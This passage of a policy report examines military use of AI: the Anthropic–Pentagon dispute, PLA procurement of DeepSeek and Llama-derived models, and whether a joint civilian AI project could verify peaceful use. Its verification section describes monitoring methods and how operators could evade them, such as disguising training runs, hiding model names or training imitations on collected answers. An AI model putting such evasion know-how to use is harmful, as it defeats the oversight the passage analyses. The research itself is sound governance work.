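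These objections apply more to the punishment than to the original demand. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, and the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop its limits months before either side said much in public. Nobody in the California case disputed the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere when Anthropic refused. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the designation had serious legal problems, but Claude did raise some real reliability concerns for the government. A calmer defence secretary would probably not have tried to cripple Anthropic, but might well have bought from someone else. It is harder to say how far a future Pentagon would compromise on a narrow limit, and a ban on all military use would be a much bigger request.

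### Allied armed forces and sovereign control

Several allied governments, which had no dispute with Anthropic, made agreements in 2025 and 2026 to get AI that they could control. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops general-purpose models. The agreement gives the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, running on French infrastructure. Mistral had already partnered with Helsing, a German defence company, in February 2025.

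Britain has relied more on American suppliers. In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract to provide the Ministry of Defence with a "sovereign" cloud service. The ministry also announced a partnership with Palantir, the American company that makes Maven's software, that could lead to work worth up to £750 million over five years. British officials seem to use "sovereignty" to mean keeping control of the data, even if a foreign firm handles it.

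The German armed forces' IT company and NATO's communications agency made a similar choice that year, buying a version of Google's cloud that runs in the customer's own data centres with no connection to the internet. Google cannot read the data or switch the system off remotely.

The Anthropic dispute suggests that this kind of isolation provides only part of what a military wants. Claude was already running on Pentagon networks that Anthropic could not reach, and the two sides still fought over the terms of use. A model on an isolated network also becomes outdated. Anthropic told the California court that it could not update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and had to train a complete replacement. A customer that wants to keep up with the most advanced models therefore needs a continuing relationship with a developer that trains them. France has gone further than Britain by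 choosing Mistral, a supplier under French law, though Mistral's models have usually trailed the best American ones.

Ministries and vendors tend to stress independence when they announce such deals, but they publish few details about permitted uses. The agreements are therefore reasonable evidence that allied governments want sovereign control, but poor evidence of how much they have obtained. They also show that a European civilian project might do little to disturb existing military work. France launched its own spy satellites while it belonged to the European Space Agency. It could likewise pay its share of a peaceful AI laboratory, which might even hire Mistral's engineers, while its armed forces went on using Mistral.

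## Procurement records from China: how civilian AI reaches the military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also get much of their AI from companies and universities. The PLA posts many of its purchasing notices online to attract bidders, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of them. These notices are some of the best public evidence of what the PLA might do with the results of a joint civilian project.

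### Military-civil fusion

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to produce civilian goods, which would help the economy and make the factories more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a pillar of his defence policy. Xi's goal is nearly the reverse of Deng's, as he wants civilian technology to reach the PLA more easily and more civilian firms to compete for its contracts. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals seem to be the same.

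Since 2017 a Communist Party commission under Xi has coordinated the policy. Much of the work falls to state-owned arms conglomerates, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence.

In China, a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the government requisition civilian property when it mobilises for defence. Neither law makes every company hand its inventions to the PLA in peacetime. The PLA mostly relies on paying suppliers, and McFaul and colleagues note that suppliers can also get subsidies, a better reputation and access to more profitable, unadvertised contracts.

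Researchers disagree about how well the policy works. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* treats the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese family of AI models, as an inevitable result of the policy. Others think the policy is fragmented and that people abroad often overstate it. The 2025 CSET study gives them some support, describing the reforms as a mixed success because newcomers still face high barriers and the state still shields its conglomerates from competition, especially for major weapons. McFaul and colleagues also could not tell whether the policy had brought in new suppliers or whether China's technology industry had simply grown. An earlier CSET paper, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed 59 Chinese articles from 2020–2022 and found that many defence experts feared the PLA was behind the American military in fielding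 AI.

This dispute is of limited importance for a joint project, because the PLA could buy frontier models from private companies even if its fusion policy were a failure. The Pentagon already buys them without any such policy.

### What the PLA asked for and bought

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an early study of this kind, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records. McFaul and colleagues used a much larger set of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 different winners. They looked closely at the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts.

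| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The companies in the last row won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the state-owned companies earned more than twice as much. Some of the "private" companies also have close ties to the state. The founder of Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, used to design fighter aircraft at a state institute, and two regional governments have invested in the company. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

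Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua University. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets for drones. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong's work included tracking fast-moving targets and a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons. East China Normal University won five contracts, although an Australian register of Chinese universities' defence ties had rated it low risk. The organisers of a joint project would probably want to hire from some of these universities.

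The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to only $535.5 million over two years, or roughly a tenth of one per cent of Chinese military spending. That total leaves out classified purchases, which may be much larger, but CSET's broad definition of "AI-related" also covers virtual reality, data collection and some ordinary drones.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted to translate Ukrainian documents, predict social unrest or produce deepfakes in bulk.

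Many of the requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. The PLA wants the kind of advantage that ship-tracking satellites gave the Soviet navy in the 1970s, and a shared civilian model might help it find American vessels.

Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of these requests led to a system that worked.

### Llama and the licence that barred military use

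Chinese military researchers adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models before Meta relaxed its licence. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) describes a paper in which six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, turned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama into ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence and answering questions about operations. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, they trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue.

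Adapting a model in this way costs very little compared with building one. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes low-rank adaptation as a crucial technique for Chinese researchers. The developer leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices that adjust its output. For example, a weight matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns contains about 26 million numbers. The developer can adjust it by adding the product of two thin matrices, 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, and so has to train only about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3 per cent as many. In the report's worked example, spillover of this kind was enough to start a race.

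ChatBIT was probably not much of a weapon. Its makers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, a year-old small model also derived from Llama, and gave a better description of the US Army Research Laboratory. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists ChatBIT as demonstrated, a step short of deployed. Researchers at a state aircraft conglomerate used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming tactics and improved their scores by about 25–31 per cent, but only in simulated air combat.

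Meta said that military use broke its terms, but it had no practical way to stop it. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers".

Meta made its exception for American defence users three days after the Reuters report. It also made exceptions for close allies such as Britain and Australia, and later for several more. The American company Scale AI produced a version of Llama called Defense Llama, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider to be at the same stage as ChatBIT.

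ChatBIT may not have caused Meta's decision, since other American AI companies were also moving into defence work in 2024. But the old licence had put the US government at a disadvantage, because Meta could easily sue American contractors who broke it, while the PLA had little to fear from a lawsuit. A joint project that released open-weight models for peaceful use only would create the same imbalance. Once one member's army was caught using the models, the other members would have a good argument for dropping the rule.

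### DeepSeek and Qwen

The PLA needs Llama less now that Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of military purchasing documents, from a six-month period in 2025, for tools built on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters reviewed some notices but could not verify all of those Jamestown had seen, according to its report in BusinessWorld.

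McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, give examples of what PLA units wanted:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In May 2025 a laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to model radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
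- In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.

Other requests involved drone swarms and propaganda. The laboratory specified a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek. DeepSeek built its model of that size on Meta's Llama, so Meta's work may have reached the PLA a second time through DeepSeek.

McFaul and Bresnick published these examples to argue for tighter limits on chip exports, shortly before Congress discussed the subject. They also think China's leading companies, not its government, build the country's best models. If they are right, a joint project that strengthened those companies would probably also help the PLA, even if the PLA never used the project's own models.

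Chinese military researchers have doubts about DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation cites experts at an army academy who found its R1 model too big for small drones. The more compact V3 could run on them, but it reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained that tests were too small to prove much.

A paper about ChatBIT shows that some researchers tried an idea, a request for a DeepSeek system shows that a unit wanted one, and an award notice shows that the PLA agreed to pay a supplier. None of these shows that soldiers use the system or that it would work in a war. Stronger evidence has to come from other sources. For the TB-001 drone, it came from foreign forces, which could watch the drone in flight. A senior designer of China's J-15 and J-35 fighters has also said that his team uses DeepSeek, though for research. Recorded Future (2025),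 a security company, concludes only that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work.

### Routes out of a joint project

Suppose that a joint project had both Chinese and American members. Its work could reach either military in several ways.

| Output | Route to the PLA | Route to the US military | What the other side might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | A supplier downloads and adapts one | A contractor does the same, if the licence allows it | Research papers, purchasing notices and contracts that name the model |
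| Access to models on the project's servers | A company or university collects the answers and trains its own model on them | A contractor does the same | Unusual patterns of use, if the project keeps records |
| Training methods and experience | Scientists return to universities that do military work | Engineers return to companies with Pentagon contracts | Job changes and publications, but little of the work itself |
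| Computing power | A military unit rents it through a supplier | An agency or contractor uses the American share | Requests for computing time, or inspections of the data centre |

The last route already has a precedent. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia chips. The purchasing records give no reason to think that a peaceful-use clause would close these routes by itself. Whether technical controls could close any of them is a separate question.

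The two sides would also have different information about each other. Chinese analysts can read American budgets, court rulings and contract papers, with the sensitive parts blacked out. American analysts depend heavily on notices that the PLA chooses to publish. Probasco and colleagues report that the notices they studied are no longer online.

Suspicion alone could damage the project. In September 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives published a report on American research money that had benefited China's military. It named Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities for their defence ties. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. A joint laboratory that employed scientists from either Chinese university would face the same questions in Congress, even if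 the university's military contracts had nothing to do with the laboratory's work.

Purchasing notices could become much less useful for catching cheating once a joint project is under way. At present a PLA unit has no reason to hide that it wants DeepSeek, since nobody will punish it for asking. A notice that named the joint project's model would be good evidence of a breach. But if such a notice could get China expelled, the unit could leave out the name, rename the model or buy it in secret.

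## Technical evidence on keeping a shared model civilian

If armies stopped naming the project's models in their purchasing notices, the project would have to find out for itself how members were using its work. Its ability to do so would depend mostly on how it released that work. A laboratory that publishes everything cannot track how others use it. Tightly restricting access to the models would make it possible to monitor nearly all use, but hospitals and companies would benefit much less.

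### Four ways to release a model

| Form of release | What a member could take into a military programme | What the project could see | What the project could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods, but no finished model | Citations and little else | Nothing after publication |
| Open weights | The whole model, to run and alter in private | Perhaps the first download | Nothing after release |
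| Monitored service | Answers, and anything a member can build from them | Requests, answers and accounts | Further access |
| Use inside a secured facility | What staff have learned, and results they may take home | Nearly all work on the model | Most copying, and any misuse it notices |

Published research mainly helps states that can afford to act on it. A member that learns how to train a better model still needs the chips and perhaps billions of dollars, so papers would probably help the American and Chinese armed forces more than those of smaller members.

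Open weights remove that cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall or patch an open-weight model after release, and that others can strip or forge the data showing where it came from. Users can also remove its built-in restrictions. A licence would add little protection, as Meta found when Chinese military researchers adapted Llama.

With a monitored service, the project keeps the model and members send requests to it. The project can refuse a request or close an account, but a member could still collect the answers and train its own model on them. The project could also store requests and answers for later checks, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model.

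Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since the records might include patients' files or a government's secrets. Some leading AI companies already let customers opt out of having their data kept. Baker and colleagues suggest several compromises, such as keeping records for only a few days, leaving them with the customer until an inspector asks for them, or storing only a small random sample. Each would make a brief military use easier to miss.

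A secured facility gives the project the most control, if the security works. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no AI company had by September 2024 reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile state would take the fourth or fifth level. A joint project would also have to guard against its host country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that confining a model to its data centre this securely would take one to five years of development.

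Even then, engineers would go home knowing how the project trained its models, which experiments had failed and whom to hire, and searches at the door cannot detect that knowledge.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an option between releasing a model's weights openly and keeping them in a secured facility. Each AI chip would have a second processor attached, which could limit what the chip did and prove to outsiders that it had followed agreed rules. The project could then give every member a locked copy of its model. Members could run their copies in private, and nobody could take the copies back, but members could not move the model to other chips or remove its safeguards.

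Letting members run their own copies of the model in private would suit a defence ministry that wanted sovereign control. That is a problem for a civilian project, because it could not see what members ask the model. Aarne and Petrie also warn that an attacker might need to break into only one device to extract the model.

### Counting chips instead of models

Nuclear inspectors can look for missing uranium, but nothing goes missing when someone copies an AI model, and the same copy can be used to plan hospital rotas or an air campaign. Models are also easy to carry. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a drive that could hold 14 models of that size, although frontier models are larger.

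Most researchers want inspectors to keep track of chips. Baker and colleagues compared the main ingredients of AI and found that high-end chips are bulky and fairly specialised. The other ingredients are harder to track, because data and algorithms take up hardly any space and electricity has many other uses.

New AI chips are easier to track than those already in use, because only a handful of companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly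 a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each.

A data centre of that size, equipped with Nvidia's H100 chips, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

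Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with at least 10,000 such chips are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They stress that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A container of 100 chips is far too small to train a frontier model, but it could probably run a trained one. The sites inspectors are most likely to miss are therefore large enough for many military uses of a shared model.

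### Detecting a training run

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running a finished one. Electricity use offers a clue, because when many chips train a model together, they calculate at high power, use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips answering users' requests have no such steady rhythm.

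*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The detector needs only a power meter that takes at least two readings a second, and inspectors could install the meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

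Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective one concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs within a day. In small-scale training, hiding also meant that the operator needed 93–267 per cent more computing power to get an equally good model. On the same chips, a month's training would take between about two months and nearly four.

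These results come from simulated data, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the detector. Two further studies used real measurements, but each from a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, they distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69 per cent. They first detected the hardest disguise only 48–88 per cent of the time, but this rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a test for the brief dip in power as a model updates.

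Inspectors cannot practise on every trick a state might invent, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the work an operator was allowed to do and treated anything different as suspicious. This method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to find a way to combine the readings. The original recording must also contain only permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of permitted work made the method miss one kind of hidden run completely.

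The three studies are not fully independent, because Kimpson worked on two of them and both sets of real measurements came from an H200 hosted by the same company. Still, they suggest that inspectors with access to a known data centre would have a good chance of detecting a large secret training run. If the other members expelled a third of detected offenders, an 87 per cent chance of detection would make the probability of expulsion about 0.29, above the 0.2 required in the worked example.

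A joint project could use such checks to show that no member was training a rival frontier model in a declared data centre. Players in a stag hunt need this kind of reassurance. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so inspectors can enter without seeing other secrets.

### Checking what a model is used for

Inspectors can't use any of these methods to find out what anyone is doing with a finished model. In Kimpson's study, the permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. An officer who used a model to plan an attack would presumably leave much the same electrical trace as a doctor who used it to summarise a patient's notes.

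Closer monitoring of the chips solves only part of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a group of AI chips. The record would help inspectors check an operator's account of its work, but the paper does not address whether that work was allowed.

Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for checking how a model is used, for example whether someone is using it to make weapons. Inspectors must know about every running copy, and every known copy must have the agreed oversight. An open-weight model fails the first condition as soon as people download it. A model that stays in one data centre could meet both if a second program screened requests and answers. Scher and Thiergart thought that such programs were one to two years from being ready, but that inspectors might struggle to confirm that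 a hostile operator was running them.

The screening program would also have to recognise a military request, and many look like civilian ones. An army translating a captured manual needs the same skill as an engineer translating a pump manual. A fisheries agency and a navy may both want to find ships in satellite images. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI as unusually small.

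Even a fairly accurate screening program could overwhelm investigators with false alarms. Suppose members send a million requests a day, of which 100 are for prohibited military work. A program that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will produce 10,089 alerts, only 90 of them correct. Investigators would have to examine more than a hundred alerts, on average, to reach one real breach, and they might not recognise it.

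Some rules would be easier to enforce. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting frontier models that are specialised for military purposes, perhaps by restricting the use of weapons data in training. This might stop a member from building a large model for choosing targets, but it wouldn't stop a member from using a general model for staff work. Baker and colleagues add that small models may often be enough for narrow military jobs. Their methods are mainly for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a unit's work to adapt a shared model on a few dozen chips would fall well below that level.

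People inside a programme may notice breaches that technical monitoring misses. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could set up whistleblower schemes and interviews in less than a year, much sooner than most technical methods. These schemes work best when many people know about a breach. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report one, but a military team using a shared model might consist of a dozen loyal officers.

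Aarne and Petrie considered whether chips could block military use, for example by shutting down inside an armed drone. They thought it would be hard for a chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

### A request for supply routes

Suppose a member asks the shared service to plan deliveries from two depots to two destinations. Depot A has 60 lorry loads, depot B has 40, and each destination needs 50. The journey from A takes 3 hours to the first destination and 5 to the second. The journey from B takes 6 hours to the first and 4 to the second.

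The best plan sends 50 loads from A to the first destination, and the remaining 10 from A and all 40 from B to the second. It takes 360 lorry-hours (50 × 3 + 10 × 5 + 40 × 4), while the worst plan that still delivers everything takes 520. The plan is the same whether the lorries carry drinking water to two flooded towns or shells to two artillery units.

| Information | Disaster relief | Offensive | Who has it |
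|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loads and journey times | 100 loads, 3–6 hours | 100 loads, 3–6 hours | The project, from the request |
| Cargo | Water, tents, medicine, fuel | Shells, food, medicine, fuel | The member's supply staff |
| Destinations | Damaged towns | Assembly areas near a border | The member, and perhaps other states' satellite analysts |
| Reason for the deadline | People are in need | Units must be ready on a set date | The member's commanders |
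| What happens after delivery | The lorries go back for more supplies | The units advance | Nobody for certain until it happens |

The project has only the first row, so it can't tell the two cases apart. It could require members to name the cargo and the destinations, but a member planning an offensive could write "water". Much of the burden would fall on honest users, such as a relief agency that might have to wait for approval while people were stranded.

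The user's identity doesn't prove whether a use is civilian or military either. Armies often deliver disaster relief, sometimes with the same lorries and drivers they would use in a war. A project with a clause as strict as CERN's might have to decide whether it could help an army deliver water. A member could ask for a relief plan in good faith and reuse it a year later for an invasion.

Other states might eventually learn more than the project did. If satellite images showed tanks at the two destinations, analysts could compare the dates and quantities with the project's records. That could help prove that the member had lied, but probably too late to prevent the offensive.

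Refusing the request might achieve little, because ordinary routing software can solve a problem this small. An advanced model would be more useful if bridges were down and someone had to revise the plan every hour from dozens of conflicting reports. An older open-weight model might do some of that work too.

### What partial limits can achieve

Monitoring a service may discourage military use even if nobody can recognise that use. Few defence ministries would want to type a war plan into a system whose records foreign inspectors could read. They could disguise simple requests, as in the supply example, but a long planning exercise that depended on secret intelligence would be harder to disguise. Many would turn to a private supplier or a national model instead.

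Keeping the newest model on the project's own servers would also delay armed forces that wanted to run it on their classified networks. They would have to wait for a weaker release, steal the model or try to train an imitation on its answers. A delay of a few months could matter while AI is improving quickly, but it would matter much less if a company were selling an equally good model.

Records could help identify who was responsible for a breach. If one member's account had sent thousands of unusual requests shortly before a similar model appeared in its army, the other members would have some evidence to discuss, not just a suspicion. They could limit that member's access without closing the service to everyone. Records would help little if the model's weights were open, since anyone might have passed on a copy.

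Much of the equipment for stronger controls does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates most of the methods best suited to verifying a treaty as speculative or in need of further research, while the methods that governments could already use have limited value for verification. A project that started soon would have to rely mainly on a monitored service, ordinary security and people willing to report breaches.

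Even imperfect controls could sometimes keep states from building military programmes. In the worked example, when a military lead was worth 3, neither state built a programme until the civilian project cut the cost of building one from 4 to 2. If controls blocked enough of that spillover to keep the cost at 3.5, both states would still hold back. But when a lead was worth 6, both states built even at the full cost of 4, so perfect controls would not have stopped them.

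## Surveys and survey experiments on support for national military AI

A separate defence programme needs public money, so voters might obstruct it even if inspectors could not. In the worked example, public opposition would add to the programme's cost of 4. But if voters wanted the programme, a government might lose support by holding back.

### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey between 28 January and 2 March 2026 among people who had signed up to answer surveys online. Ipsos set quotas so that each sample roughly matched the country's adult internet users in age, gender and region. It removed more than 1,600 people who rushed, gave repetitive answers or failed attention checks.

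Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In three, the AI had no direct part in killing. It found enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommended evacuation routes, or controlled drones that disrupted enemy communications. In the other three, it identified targets for future air strikes, suggested attacks during combat, or ran a defence system that found and destroyed enemy units without human intervention. The table gives the average ratings.

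| Country | All six uses | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | Autonomous defence system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| France | 4.97 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| United States | 4.88 | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
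| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but only the British rated it below the midpoint of 4. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. The ranking in the first column is also less reliable than it appears, because statistical tests supported strict comparisons between countries only when lethal and non-lethal uses were analysed separately.

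In France, 433 of the 1,000 respondents felt unable to assess at least one of the six uses, as did 311 in the United States.

Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support. With other attitudes held constant, people who rated AI's benefits one point higher rated the military uses 0.45 points higher on average. Each extra point of willingness to use military force predicted 0.17 points more support. Moral objection to machines that kill barely predicted overall support, though people who objected rated the autonomous system lower.

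If enthusiasm for AI increases support for its military uses, disappointment with AI might reduce that support. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 American adults surveyed in June, reports that optimism about AI's effects on jobs, productivity and the economy has declined. But Jungherr and colleagues questioned people only once, so they cannot show that a change in attitudes to AI in general would change support for its military uses.

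Distrust of a rival only weakly predicted support for military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more favourable to military AI, but by no more than about 0.05 points for each point of trust. At that rate, someone with complete trust in Russia and someone with none would differ by only 0.3 points. Trust in China had no clear link with support anywhere, even in Taiwan. However, none of the six questions mentioned a rival's military AI, so the answers can't show how people would react to learning about it.

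### What people say when a rival has the weapon

A survey experiment can test this more directly by giving randomly chosen groups different information and then asking them all the same question. Researchers can then attribute differences in the answers to the information. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an early example. People given no context tended to oppose autonomous weapons, but support rose when Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary, for instance to protect American troops. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of a talk by Horowitz in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, reports him saying that moral qualms disappeared once adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

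The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, criticised Horowitz's experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She thought his scenarios were biased in favour of the weapons. He replied that he had told some participants the weapons were no more effective than other weapons, but acknowledged that he had not tested a scenario in which they were clearly worse. His convenience sample also did not represent the whole population.

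Carpenter's objection is a good one if the aim is to learn people's moral beliefs. But Horowitz's method is probably more useful for predicting resistance to a defence programme, because a government defending its programme would be sure to mention rival countries.

*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a later survey of 2,500 Americans, supports his result. Telling respondents that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for the weapons, and so did telling them that allies were. Fear of attack may therefore be only part of the explanation. Some people may dislike falling behind, or find a weapon more acceptable once friendly countries are building it.

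Gallup's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39 per cent of Americans supported their country's development of AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, but that 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against if other nations developed them first. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The Axios headline names China, but the question, as Axios reports it, was about another country in general.

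This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. If the same people answered both questions, the second may have suggested that they should change their minds. But the result agrees with those of the two experiments, and together they make it quite likely that a rival's programme increases American support for a matching one.

There is much less evidence from other countries. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the type of enemy had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons, and support was highest in China. But the experiment did not vary whether the enemy also had autonomous weapons.

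These studies also don't test the case that matters most for a civilian project, in which people are reassured that a rival is holding back. Participants are instead told that a rival has a weapon or is building one. Reassurance from a successful project might reduce support for a national programme, but perhaps by less than alarming news about a rival increases it, especially if people doubted the inspectors.

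### The effect of wording

In December 2020, Ipsos found much stronger opposition to autonomous weapons than it did in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62 per cent of people in 28 countries opposed using them and 21 per cent supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, commissioned the 2020 survey.

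The two surveys covered different countries, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between them. But wording probably explains some of the difference. The earlier question was about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while the later one described a defence system destroying "enemy units on the battlefield". Even within the 2026 survey, Americans seemed to contradict themselves. They agreed, at an average of 6.05 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Yet they gave the autonomous defence system, which would make such decisions, an average of 4.31.

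People can also support international limits on military AI while wanting their own country to have it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 74 per cent of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to enforce it. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that news of other countries' weapons raised support for American ones, but competition from other countries did not change support for global limits on military AI. The two views are consistent if people see the race as a stag hunt, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will arm if it expects others to.

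Answers from China are especially hard to interpret, because people there may be reluctant to criticise the armed forces, even in an online survey. Chinese respondents rated their trust in their own country to behave responsibly in the world at 6.17 out of 7, while Americans rated theirs at 4.64. The difference could reflect caution, patriotism or both. But people in Taiwan, who can criticise their military freely, were almost as favourable to military AI as people in China, so caution probably does not fully explain China's high scores.

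### Officials, officers and AI researchers

Officials know more about military programmes than most voters do, and have more influence over them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, including former US under secretaries and retired generals and admirals.

Many respondents were uneasy about the race. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61 per cent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level at which they would still want to push for American leadership. More than a third called the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", and nobody gave any other risk that rating.

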